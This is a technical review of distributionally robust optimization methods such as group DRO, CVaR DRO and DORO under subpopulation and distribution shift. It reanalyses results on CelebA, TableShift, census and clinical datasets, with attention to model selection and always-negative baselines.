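Discarding outliers raised the score in all six comparisons, but by very different amounts. On CelebA, it added 5.7 points to CVaR DRO, which is clearly more than noise, but only 0.6 points to chi-square DRO, which may be noise. On COMPAS, DORO is less than half a point above standard training. DORO also had an extra setting to tune, which gave it more chances of a good result.

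Most of the improvement on CelebA came from plain CVaR DRO, which gained 12.5 points over standard training. That is far more than the 2.6 points in SubpopBench, but here the researchers used group labels in the validation data to choose models. CVaR DRO also lowered average accuracy by 12 points.

DORO worked best on CelebA with $\alpha$ around 0.25, although the smallest group is only about 0.8% of the data. Wrong labels may explain the gap. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of the CelebA data is noise, based on the values of $\epsilon$ that worked best. If those photos had the highest losses, they would make up more than 60% of the worst 0.8%.

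#### Unstable training

On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of CVaR DRO varied from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of 21.5 points, compared with 8.6 for standard training. CVaR-DORO reduced this to 16.8, still nearly twice the figure for standard training. The standard deviation of average accuracy was 0.7 points with standard training, 11.5 with CVaR DRO and 4.0 with CVaR-DORO.

On COMPAS, the robust losses fell steadily while accuracy fluctuated, so Zhai and colleagues don't think the optimizer was failing. Accuracy may have fluctuated because the examples with the highest loss change as the model learns. Training puts more weight on one set of examples until their loss falls, and by then the model has become worse on others.

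#### Limits of the theory

DORO's guarantee is weak when the smallest group is small. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data is noise, the loss of the worst group on clean data is at most three times the DORO objective or

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}},$$

whichever is larger, where $\sigma$ bounds the root-mean-square loss. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this term is about 3.0$\sigma$. But a group with a tenth of the data can't have a mean loss above 3.2$\sigma$ in any case. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence, and that its way of filtering can fail even at estimating a mean from data with outliers.

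Zhai, Dan and colleagues, who also developed DORO, proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) that in very wide networks, reweighting converges to nearly the same model as standard training if the training error reaches zero and every example's weight settles at a positive value. This fits the 2019 CelebA experiment, in which group DRO gained nothing until Sagawa and colleagues added strong regularization.

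### Group labels for validation only

Accuracy varies so much during training that the result depends heavily on which model the researchers keep. Zhai and colleagues tried to choose models without group labels, for instance by picking the one with the lowest CVaR loss on validation data, but found no satisfactory rule.

Gourabathina and colleagues report worst-group accuracy with and without group labels in the validation data. Their seven datasets include two that are new to this report, GRACE (an international registry of patients with acute heart problems) and MIMIC-IV (a set of intensive-care records).

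| Dataset | Standard training, no labels | CVaR DRO, no labels | Standard training, validation labels | CVaR DRO, validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1 | 38.3 | 72.1 | 76.2 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 48.2 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 62.9 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 60.2 | 57.6 | 62.2 |
| GRACE | 93.3 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 88.9 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 75.5 | 69.1 | 75.5 |
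| CheXpert | 41.7 | 50.2 | 41.7 | 50.2 |

CVaR DRO beat standard training on five of the seven datasets with validation labels and on three without them. Its large deficit on MultiNLI mostly disappeared with the labels. The scores without labels on the five older datasets are identical to those in SubpopBench, so they aren't independent evidence.

The change on MIMIC-IV is the most striking, but class resampling also did badly there without labels (45.6%), so worst-class accuracy may be a poor guide for choosing models on that dataset. Model selection doesn't explain all the results, however. On GRACE, CVaR DRO reached 47.5% when the validation data had labels for age only, compared with 88.7% when it had no labels.

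JTT also scores much higher in studies that have validation labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 81.5% on CelebA, compared with 48.3% in SubpopBench. Yang and colleagues found that going without validation labels lowered scores by less than 2 points on average across all methods, so the labels probably account for only part of this difference. The original JTT experiments may also have used better hyperparameters than the SubpopBench search found.

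### Tests with added label noise in 2026

Jo and colleagues randomly flipped some training labels in Waterbirds and CelebA. They compared group DRO, which had group labels for all the training data, with AFR, which retrains the last layer with extra weight on high-loss examples. Their own method, POTER, gives more weight to training examples whose features are similar to those of minority examples from the same class in a small validation set, regardless of their loss.

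| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Waterbirds | AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| CelebA | AFR | 80.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 58.8 |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

Group labels did not protect group DRO from label noise. If the groups are defined using the noisy class labels, the noise also puts examples in the wrong groups. On Waterbirds, flipping 10% of the labels would move about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land into the waterbirds-on-land group, which would have only about 50 real waterbirds. Group DRO would then put its weight on a group that consists mostly of landbirds.

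POTER held up much better, but it needs a validation set with correct class and group labels. The comparison has no scores for standard training on the noisy data, so it doesn't show how much of the decline is specific to methods that use the loss.

High-loss examples can still be useful when many labels are wrong. In the same study, JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.3% on colored digits with 25% of the labels wrong, while standard training reached 3.4%. Color is such a strong misleading clue that most of the first model's errors are probably digits with an unusual color for their label, which are the examples JTT needs.

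*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also found that giving extra weight to high-loss examples worked better than giving it to random ones when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. The paper argues that mislabeled examples have erratic losses, so they don't stay among the highest-loss examples for long, while examples from a neglected group do. However, the test used CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten balanced classes and no labeled minority groups, so it doesn't show that a neglected group would benefit.

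## TableShift results on tabular data

On TableShift, group DRO and related methods did no better on average than standard training of the same neural network. Decision trees with standard training did better than both.

These results are average accuracies on a new domain, such as patients with a type of insurance missing from the training data. Gardner and colleagues did not report worst-group accuracy.

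### The tasks and the three kinds of DRO

The table lists the 15 tasks and the share of positive cases in each test set. The last five tasks have only one training domain.

| Task | What the model predicts | OOD test domain | Positives, ID → OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | Whether a student gets the next question right on a tutoring platform | 10 new schools | 69.5% → 43.7% |
| College Scorecard | Whether a college has a low completion rate | Other kinds of college, such as seminaries and art schools | 12.7% → 31.1% |
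| ICU mortality | Whether an intensive-care patient dies in hospital | Patients on Medicare or Medicaid | 8.5% → 12.4% |
| ICU length of stay | Whether a patient stays over 3 days | Patients on Medicare | 39.8% → 45.6% |
| Hospital Readmission | Whether a diabetic patient returns within 30 days | Patients admitted through the emergency room | 41.6% → 49.4% |
| Diabetes | Whether a person has diabetes | Everyone except non-Hispanic white people | 12.7% → 17.4% |
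| Voting | Whether a person votes for president | Southern states | 80.4% → 75.4% |
| Food Stamps | Whether a poor family gets food stamps | Four southern states | 19.1% → 22.0% |
| Unemployment | Whether an adult is unemployed | People who did not finish high school | 3.4% → 5.2% |
| Income | Whether a worker earns at least $56,000 | New England | 32.1% → 39.8% |
| HELOC | Whether a borrower falls 90 days behind | People with low credit scores | 25.5% → 56.9% |
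| Public Health Insurance | Whether a person on a low income has public insurance | People with disabilities | 22.4% → 63.6% |
| Sepsis | Whether a patient develops sepsis within 6 hours | Patients in intensive care for over 47 hours | 1.2% → 7.5% |
| Childhood Lead | Whether a child has high blood lead | Poor households | 2.9% → 8.0% |
| Hypertension | Whether a person has high blood pressure | People who are overweight or obese | 40.2% → 58.4% |

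Some of these splits follow a known problem, such as medical studies with mostly white participants. Where no split was obvious, Gardner and colleagues held out each domain in turn and kept the split with the largest accuracy drop for tree models. They first split the sepsis data by hospital, but tuned standard models had no shift gap, so they split by length of stay instead.

TableShift compares 19 methods. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Three are gradient-boosted tree methods, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. CatBoost performed best of these three. The rest are newer neural networks for tabular data and methods designed to handle distribution shift.

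Three of the robust methods are versions of DRO:

- **By domain:** this is group DRO with, for instance, each admission source as a group. It needs several training domains.
- **By class:** this is group DRO with the positives as one group and the negatives as the other. It should help most when the share of positives changes.
- **Without groups:** this is either CVaR or chi-square DRO. The hyperparameter search chose between them, so the results don't show how each did separately.

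All three train an MLP, so comparing them with the standard MLP shows the effect of the training objective. The hyperparameter search also covered group DRO's step size, from 0.0001 to 1, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in WILDS. A fourth version, adversarial DRO by class, was too slow for the two largest datasets.

### The missing ASSISTments scores

The published averages over the ten tasks with several training domains aren't directly comparable, because group DRO's average leaves out ASSISTments. Group DRO averages 79.1% OOD accuracy and the MLP 77.4%, but the MLP's score of 58.3% on ASSISTments lowers its average. Gardner and colleagues didn't run group DRO on that task because treating about 700 training schools as separate groups was impractical.

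The table gives the OOD accuracy of each method on the other nine tasks. The averages in the last three rows are recomputed from the individual scores.

| Task | MLP | DRO by domain | DRO without groups | DRO by class | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College Scorecard | 84.5 | 82.9 | 86.2 | 81.7 | 88.5 |
| ICU mortality | 87.7 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| Hospital Readmission | 61.2 | 60.0 | 57.8 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
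| Diabetes | 83.2 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| ICU length of stay | 54.4 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 67.4 |
| Voting | 86.0 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| Food Stamps | 81.5 | 81.7 | 81.9 | 75.2 | 82.5 |
| Unemployment | 96.0 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 92.6 | 96.2 |
| Income | 81.3 | 81.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| **Average OOD** | 79.5 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 81.8 |
| **Average ID** | 83.5 | 83.2 | 83.3 | 81.8 | 85.3 |
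| **Shift gap** | −4.0 | −4.1 | −3.9 | −3.8 | −3.5 |

On the nine tasks other than ASSISTments, the MLP's OOD scores average 79.5% (715.8/9) and group DRO's average 79.1% (712.1/9), so group DRO is 0.4 points behind. The MLP's published average of 77.4% covers ten tasks, including ASSISTments, where it scores 58.3%. Comparing group DRO's nine-task average with that figure puts group DRO 1.7 points ahead.

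The 0.4 points come almost entirely from College Scorecard, Hospital Readmission and Voting. On the other six tasks, group DRO and the MLP are within 0.2 points of each other. They have the same score on Diabetes, perhaps because all the training data seem to come from non-Hispanic white people. With only one group, group DRO is the same as standard training.

CatBoost's lead of 2.2 points over the MLP also depends heavily on one task. On ICU length of stay, the MLP and all three versions of DRO did no better than answering "no" for every patient, while CatBoost was 13 points more accurate. On the other eight tasks, its lead averages 0.9 points.

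Gardner and colleagues also compared each method's OOD accuracy with the best that any method reached on the same task. On the nine tasks that both methods ran on, group DRO averages 96.2% of the best score and the MLP 96.7%. The MLP's average over all 15 tasks, including the six without group DRO results, is 96.1%.

#### Do robust methods narrow the gap?

Gardner and colleagues conclude that robust methods tend to reduce shift gaps by lowering ID accuracy without raising OOD accuracy. In their plot of average ID against average OOD accuracy, the standard models lie along one line, and many of the robust methods lie along another line with lower ID accuracy.

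The missing ASSISTments scores seem to explain the two lines. The MLP's accuracy on ASSISTments was 93.3% ID and 58.3% OOD, so including this task raises a method's ID average and lowers its OOD average. In the published averages, the gap is at least 6.8 points for every method that ran on ASSISTments and at most 6.6 for every method that didn't.

| Method | Ran on ASSISTments | Gap in published averages | Gap on the nine shared tasks |
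|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Yes | −7.1 | −4.0 |
| CatBoost | Yes | −6.8 | −3.5 |
| DRO without groups | Yes | −7.0 | −3.9 |
| DRO by class | Yes | −7.0 | −3.8 |
| DRO by domain | No | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| CORAL | No | −4.7 | −4.7 |
| IRM | No | −5.1 | −5.1 |

On the nine shared tasks, CORAL and IRM have larger gaps between ID and OOD accuracy than the MLP. They lose ID accuracy, as Gardner and colleagues say, but they lose even more OOD accuracy. DRO by class is the only method in the table that roughly fits Gardner and colleagues' description. Its gap is 0.2 points smaller than the MLP's, but its OOD accuracy is 1.5 points lower.

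### When the model always answers "no"

Neural networks in TableShift sometimes predicted the same label for every example. A model that always predicts the negative class is easy to recognize because its accuracy equals the share of negatives. The table gives OOD accuracy on the five tasks with one training domain.

| Task | Always "no" | MLP | DRO without groups | DRO by class | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
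| Childhood Lead | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Sepsis | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| HELOC | 43.1 | 53.8 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 58.2 |
| Hypertension | 41.6 | 58.3 | 41.6 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| Public Health Insurance | 36.4 | 61.2 | 64.7 | 36.4 | 69.0 |

The Childhood Lead and Sepsis datasets are almost useless for evaluating the methods. Nearly all the methods match the accuracy of a model that always predicts negative, because positives are so rare that finding some of them hardly changes accuracy.

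On HELOC, choosing models by ID accuracy seems to have caused the poor results. Always answering "no" is correct for 207 of the 278 people in the ID test set, and the MLP was correct for 204. But on the 6,914 people with low credit scores, the MLP was correct for about 740 more people than always answering "no" would be. Several networks with standard training also scored 43.1%, so the problem was not specific to DRO.

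DRO by class did worst on Public Health Insurance, where it should have had an advantage. The share of positives rose from 22% ID to 64% OOD, which would not change the accuracy of a model that performs equally well on both classes. DRO by class had an accuracy of 77.6% ID and 36.4% OOD, exactly what a model would get by always predicting the negative class.

The selection rule may be responsible here too. Suppose one of the 100 trials produced a model that classified 73% of both the positives and the negatives correctly. Its accuracy would be 73% in both domains, 12 points higher than the MLP's on people with disabilities. But a model that predicted "no" for everyone would have 77.6% ID accuracy, so the rule would select it instead. A trial can easily produce such a model, because a network that has learned nothing can equalize the losses of the two classes by predicting a probability of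 50% for everyone. If its predictions are all slightly below 50%, they all count as "no".

The selection rule can't explain why DRO without groups failed on Hypertension. On in-distribution data, this form of DRO scored 59.8% and the MLP 66.4%, so the search apparently found no DRO model that did better than always predicting "no".

One possible reason is that high blood pressure is hard to predict from survey answers. Suppose 70% of people with certain answers have it. A model trained the standard way predicts 70% for all of them, which gives the 30% without it a loss of 1.20. CVaR DRO with $\alpha=0.3$ counts only the loss on that 30%, and predicting 50% for everyone lowers the objective to 0.69. When many cases are hard to predict, the objective therefore pushes the model's predictions toward 50%.

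DRO by class had the opposite problem on Food Stamps and Unemployment, where its average accuracy was 75.2% and 92.6%, about 2 to 3 points below always answering "no". It probably found more of the rare positives but produced many more false alarms, as group DRO did on CheXpert. Its accuracy on the positives may have improved considerably, but average accuracy can't show this.

#### Gains for DRO without groups

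DRO without groups scored 86.2% on College Scorecard, compared with 84.5% for the MLP. But when Gardner and colleagues repeated the MLP's whole hyperparameter search twice with new random seeds, the MLP reached 85.9% both times. Most of the 1.7-point gain therefore seems to be due to chance.

Gardner and colleagues describe the variation between searches as minimal, but it is often larger than the differences between DRO and the MLP. On Hypertension, the MLP scored 58.3%, 59.7% and 59.8% in its three searches. DRO by class leads the lowest of these scores by 2.1 points but the highest by only 0.6.

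The 3.5-point gain for DRO without groups on Public Health Insurance is more promising. The test set has over 800,000 people, so sampling error is tiny. The gain is also larger than the variation between searches on the tasks where Gardner and colleagues measured it, but they ran only one search per method on this task. Tabular ResNet, a deeper network, achieved a similar improvement with standard training, reaching 67.2%.

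### Label shift and the shift gap

Shift gaps in TableShift tend to be larger where the share of positive labels changes more. Gardner and colleagues measure label shift as the square of this change, and it has a correlation of about 0.7 with the size of the gap across all tasks and methods. The correlation is less certain than the number of results (over 200) suggests, because they come from only 15 shifts.

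Some of this link follows from how accuracy is calculated. Let $\pi$ be the share of positives, $s$ the accuracy on positives and $t$ the accuracy on negatives. Overall accuracy is $\pi s+(1-\pi)t$. If $s$ and $t$ stay the same in the new domain, the shift gap is

$$(\pi_{\text{OOD}}-\pi_{\text{ID}})(s-t).$$

The gap is zero if the model does equally well on both classes and largest if it always predicts the same class.

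On Public Health Insurance, label shift alone could account for the MLP's entire drop in accuracy. A model that correctly classifies 44% of positives and 91% of negatives in both domains would score 80.8% ID and 61.2% OOD, the same as the MLP. The MLP's actual accuracy within each class may still have changed.

Label shift can explain only a small part of the gap on ASSISTments. Even if the MLP classified every positive correctly, it must also have classified at least 78% of the negatives correctly to reach 93.3% ID accuracy. The change in the share of positives could then lower its accuracy by at most 6 points, but its accuracy fell by 35. Something else about the new schools must have made their students much harder to predict.

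Gardner and colleagues also report that ID accuracy and label shift together explain more than 99% of the variance in OOD accuracy. This figure is probably too high, because the same kind of regression on the MLP's 15 scores explains about 84%. Measuring the variance around zero instead of the mean would raise this to 99%, which may be how they got their figure. The published label-shift values for Diabetes and Hypertension also appear to be swapped, since the share of positives rose by 5 points for Diabetes and 18 for Hypertension.

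TableShift found no clear link between concept shift and the gap in accuracy between the original and new domains. However, its measure can't detect concept shift directly because it compares a network's internal activations in the two domains without using labels from the new one.

### Group DRO on stronger networks

An MLP is not the best network for tables, so group DRO might do better with a stronger one. Gardner and colleagues tested this on five of the tasks with tabular ResNet, FT-Transformer and NODE. FT-Transformer treats each column as a token, as a language model treats words. NODE imitates an ensemble of decision trees but can be trained like a neural network. On Childhood Lead, every combination of network and training method again scored 92.0%. The table gives OOD accuracy on the other four tasks, with standard training first and group DRO second.

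| Task | FT-Transformer | NODE | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| College Scorecard | 85.9 → 81.5 | 84.4 → 83.5 | 85.4 → 82.4 |
| Food Stamps | 81.6 → 79.5 | 82.2 → 82.2 | 82.0 → 81.8 |
| Hypertension | 60.4 → 60.8 | 59.7 → 59.2 | 60.8 → 59.0 |
| Voting | 85.5 → 85.8 | 85.1 → 86.0 | 83.6 → 84.7 |

Group DRO lowered accuracy in seven of the 12 comparisons and raised it in four, with an average change of −0.9 points. The gains on Voting are all within the margin of error, because that test set has only 2,772 people. FT-Transformer's drop in accuracy on College Scorecard is larger than the variation between searches. It scored between 83.0% and 85.9% in three searches with standard training, and 81.5% with group DRO.

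Averaged over the nine tasks, group DRO didn't improve even the MLP, a weak model. This doesn't support Gardner and colleagues' suggestion that group DRO may mainly help weak models. The Hypertension results are hard to interpret because the task has only one training domain and the paper does not state which groups were used.

### Tests with tabular foundation models

Since 2023, researchers have developed foundation models for tables. They train TabPFN, the best known, on a huge number of artificial tables before applying it to any real task. To classify a record, TabPFN takes that record and the task's training records as input and predicts the label without changing its parameters.

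Pretrained tabular foundation models still show shift gaps on TableShift. *Empirical Evaluation Of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo et al., 2026) tested nine of them on HELOC, Voting and Childhood Lead, and found AUROC gaps of 0.003 to 0.060. As in the original TableShift study, models that did better in-distribution also tended to do better out-of-distribution.

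The gap was largest on Childhood Lead and only moderate on HELOC, although HELOC has by far the larger label shift. This makes sense because changing only the proportions of positives and negatives doesn't affect AUROC. Models also differed in AUROC on Childhood Lead, where nearly every method had the same accuracy. The Voting results aren't directly comparable with the original ones, because Loza and colleagues used about nine times as many training records.

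Boosted trees still did better than TabPFN v2, an earlier version of TabPFN. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models on nine datasets with distribution shifts, some from TableShift. The boosted-tree methods CatBoost and XGBoost had the best average ranks (2.0 and 2.25), while TabPFN v2 averaged 4.25 and the MLP came last with 6.0. Cheng and colleagues limited the datasets to 50,000 records, partly because TabPFN v2 could not handle larger ones.

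Neither study tested DRO. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) combined DRO with a newer version, TabPFN-3, in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, but they used datasets outside TableShift and worst-group accuracy as the main score. They had no group labels for training, so they clustered the records within each class and used the clusters as groups.

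TabPFN-3 classifies a record by a weighted vote of the training records, with more weight on those it treats as relevant. Kim and colleagues used group DRO to adjust only the parameters that set these weights, which are 0.016% of the model's total. In a simulation, the adjustment raised the share of weight on records from the same group from 23% to 56% for the typical minority record.

Across five real datasets, group DRO raised TabPFN-3's average worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 72.6%. Adjusting the same parameters with standard training gave 47.3%, so the gain came from the objective. Group DRO also raised the average accuracy over groups from 73.8% to 79.3%, but this average weights groups equally, whatever their size, unlike the average accuracy in TableShift.

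Each group in these tests combines a class with an attribute such as sex, and each cluster also lies within a class. Some of the gain may therefore come from weighting the rarer class more heavily, as in SubpopBench. In TableShift, such weighting could lower average accuracy, as DRO by class did on Food Stamps.

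## Other tests on census, income and hospital data

*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) measured worst-group accuracy, which TableShift leaves out, on tabular data. It found that tree ensembles with standard training did at least as well as group DRO on the worst group. Some later studies found large gains for group DRO, but these gains depend heavily on how the researchers defined the groups and how good their standard model was.

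### Tree ensembles and the worst group

The tree study compared 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, with more than 340,000 configurations in total. Two binary attributes divide each dataset into four groups.

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 499,350 | Whether a person has a high income | Race, sex |
| ACS Public Coverage | 341,487 | Whether a person has public health insurance | Race, sex |
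| BRFSS | 175,745 | Whether a person has diabetes | Race, sex |
| LARC | 169,032 | Whether a student is at risk of a poor grade | Minority status, sex |
| Adult | 48,845 | Whether a person has a high income | Race, sex |
| COMPAS | 7,215 | Whether a defendant reoffends | Race, sex |
| Communities & Crime | 1,994 | Whether a community has high crime | Income level, race |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Whether a borrower is a credit risk | Age, sex |

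The robust methods included group DRO, CVaR and chi-square DRO, and both versions of DORO, all applied to an MLP. The researchers tried every combination of network settings and DRO settings, so each DRO method had more chances to get a good result than the plain MLP. The four tree methods minimized the average loss and did not use the groups.

On ACS Income, ACS Public Coverage and LARC, XGBoost had significantly higher accuracy than group DRO and chi-square DRO, both overall and on the worst group. The only methods with higher worst-group accuracy than the tree-based models were CVaR-DORO on Adult and a fairness method on Communities & Crime, and neither difference was significant.

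The trees had good worst-group accuracy whichever score Gardner and colleagues used to choose a model, while robust networks that did well on one score often did badly on another.

This comparison changes both the model and the objective, so it doesn't show that group DRO fails to improve an MLP. Trees tend to be more accurate than MLPs on tabular data, and that advantage can extend to the worst group. Adding DRO to trees isn't straightforward, because DRO objectives require a model whose parameters can be updated by gradient steps, such as a neural network.

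Group DRO also has less to correct when the groups aren't defined partly by class. Suppose half of the men and a fifth of the women in a dataset have a high income, and the other columns don't help predict income. The best possible accuracy is then 50% for men and 80% for women, and giving the men more weight can't raise their accuracy above 50%.

### Income and insurance in different states

People with the same job and education can earn different amounts in different states, partly for reasons that the census doesn't record. A model trained in one state can therefore be wrong in another, even if the two populations have similar recorded characteristics. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of concept shift with US census data.

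They used three tasks: predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, lives at the same address as a year ago, or has public health insurance. For each task, they trained models on 20,000 people from one of 51 state-level populations and tested them on 20,000 people from another. This gives 51 × 50 = 2,550 pairs per task, or 7,650 in total. They also split each drop in performance into a part due to a change in the distribution of features and a part due to a change in the relation between features and label. The second part was usually larger.

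The study included five DRO methods, all of which used the ordinary columns of the table as input. CVaR, chi-square and KL DRO reweight the training examples. Wasserstein DRO changes the examples by a limited distance, and unified DRO does both.

The researchers' own method writes each record as text, uses a language model to turn the text into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and trains a small network on the embedding. They chose hyperparameters for all trained models using 32 labeled people from the test state. This is generous to the DRO methods, since such labels are often unavailable.

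Where the best method led the runner-up by more than a point of macro F1, the embedding network still came first in 85% of pairs for income, 78% for address and 45% for insurance. All other methods combined, including DRO and tree ensembles, therefore won at most 15%, 22% and 55%. Trees probably won some of that 55%, because the embeddings did not consistently beat them on insurance.

Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned the embedding network on another 32 labeled people from the new state, which raised its share of clear wins on insurance from 45% to 56%. Its macro F1 rose by an average of only 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs, but by 5.4 points on the 500 insurance pairs with the strongest concept shift, where it ended 2.2 points above XGBoost.

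On two of the three tasks, the researchers also got better results when they used half of 64 labeled people for fine-tuning and half for model selection than when they used all 64 for selection. They always trained the embedding network to minimize the average loss, so these experiments don't show whether DRO would improve the network further.

Zeng and colleagues write that DRO had already proved ineffective against real shifts in tabular data on an earlier benchmark, WhyShift. Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong introduced WhyShift, which has 169 pairs of training and test populations, in the 2023 paper *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Liu and Namkoong worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

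#### Why the worst case can be the wrong one

DRO without groups prepares a model for one kind of change, which may not be the one that occurs. Suppose 600 of a state's 1,000 graduates have a high income, as do 200 of its 1,000 other workers. If a standard model predicts these shares as probabilities, its highest losses are on the 200 high earners without a degree (1.61 each) and the 400 low earners with one (0.92 each). Given these losses, CVaR DRO with $\alpha=0.3$ puts all its weight on those 600 people.

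Now suppose that in a poorer state, only 450 graduates and 100 other workers have a high income. The number of graduates with a low income rises from 400 to 550, so giving them more weight helps. High earners without a degree become half as common, but a third of the weight goes to them.

CVaR DRO has prepared the model for a state where education predicts income less well. In the poorer state, incomes are instead lower at both levels of education. A few labeled examples from that state can show this, but the training losses can't.

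### Adult Income with a different mix of education

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest gains for group DRO on tabular data. The task was to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, using a version of Adult with 47,621 people. The training data had equal numbers of people at each education level, while the test data kept the natural proportions.

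The researchers combined three racial categories with the two income classes to form six groups. The table gives mean accuracies over ten runs.

| Method | Average of the six groups | Worst group | Best group minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 54.7 | 8.2 | 91.5 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 51.7 | 2.9 | 97.1 |
| Group DRO | 69.5 | 56.1 | 25.7 |
| Group DRO with shifts inside each group | 71.5 | 61.3 | 19.3 |

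Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 48 points, far more than the variation between runs. But the gain is less impressive than it looks because the standard model predicted "no" for almost everyone.

The 54.7% average partly reflects the researchers' decision to give the six groups equal weight. A model that always answers "no" would score 50% on this measure, because it would be right on the three low-income groups and wrong on the three high-income groups. Its ordinary accuracy would be 76%, the share of low earners in the dataset. The standard model's accuracy on its best group was nearly 100%. If it did about as well on all three low-income groups, its ordinary accuracy was about 78%.

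A 55% average therefore doesn't by itself show that the baseline was weak. Its accuracy on high earners is better evidence. Under the same assumption, the standard model correctly identified only about a tenth of them, averaged over the three racial categories, even though it had information on age, education, occupation and marital status.

Short training is a likely reason. The listed settings are 200 updates with a learning rate of 0.1, and a network can learn little more in its first updates than that most people have low incomes. Group DRO counteracts this early on because the high-income groups have the highest losses. Longer training, class resampling or a lower decision threshold might achieve much of the same gain, but the experiment includes none of these baselines.

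The gain also depended on the test population. When the researchers varied the share of people with more education from 10% to 90%, worst-group accuracy was around 40–45% for group DRO and less than 10% for standard training. Their own method, in the last row of the table, also accounts for changes in the features within each group. Its worst-group accuracy stayed at 60–63%. In the first test, its lead over group DRO was 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.3.

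In the tree study, which also used Adult, no robust method significantly beat the trees on the worst group. The groups in that study combined race with sex. The groups here include income, so group DRO can also correct the imbalance between high and low earners.

### Group DRO when the source is the group

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is a large empirical study of DRO for clinical models that perform much worse for some patients than for others.

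As with CXRMultisite, a model trained on records from several hospitals can learn to recognize the hospital. If staff at one hospital selected notes because they mention drug use, the model will overestimate drug use once that hospital starts sending ordinary notes. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this provenance shift and tests 18 training methods against it.

They fine-tuned BERT on six text datasets, three of them made up of clinical notes. In every dataset, they made the two classes equally common and took half of the examples from each of two sources. For some datasets, they used an attribute such as sex as the source. In training, about 20% of the examples from one source and 80% from the other were positive. The main test reversed these percentages.

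The table gives worst-group accuracy on the reversed data, averaged over five runs. Downsampling discards examples until source and class are unrelated.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Source or attribute | Standard training | Group DRO | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | Drug abuse | Hospital | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| MIMIC-Location | Death in hospital | Type of admission | 37 | 36 | 47 |
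| HateSpeech | Hate speech | Source of the text | 51 | 50 | 61 |
| MIMIC-SubpopBench | Death in hospital | Sex | 28 | 28 | 51 |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | Fiction or not | 36 | 35 | 63 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Mention of Black people | 51 | 52 | 72 |

On all six datasets, group DRO stayed within a point of standard training and downsampling did better. This is probably because group DRO used only the source as the group. Predicting the label from the source is right 80% of the time in both sources, so the shortcut causes no difference in loss between them that group DRO could correct. Reweighting the sources wouldn't help either, because 20% of the examples in one and 80% in the other would still be positive.

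The chosen step sizes are also consistent with this. They were 0.01 on HateSpeech and 0.0 after rounding on the other five datasets, although the listed search range starts at 0.1. With a step size near zero, the group weights hardly change, and since every method drew equally from both sources, group DRO was then almost the same as standard training.

Downsampling uses the combination of source and class. If group DRO also used that combination, the reversed test data would be a mixture of its training groups, and its guarantee would apply. Group DRO gained more than 50 points on MIMICNotes in SubpopBench, where the groups combined sex and class, which suggests that including class in the groups can matter a lot. The toolkit results show that source alone is a poor choice of group for this shift, but they don't include group DRO with groups that combine source and class.

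### Patients with different tests

In their 2026 paper on patients who have had different medical tests, Konti and colleagues also compared plain group DRO with standard training. They used three datasets:

- **NHANES:** 17,005 adults in a US health survey, grouped by how much of the assessment they completed. The task is to predict cardiovascular disease.
- **Fed-Heart:** 920 patients from four hospitals, which recorded different features. The task is to predict heart disease.
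- **EMBED:** 128,680 breast-exam records, grouped by the available image views. The task is to assign one of four levels of breast density.

When trained on each group's own features, the model has a separate encoder for each group and a shared final part. The researchers also trained single models on only the features that all groups share, and made versions of the datasets in which the groups share no features. The table gives accuracy and loss, each for the group that does worst on that measure.

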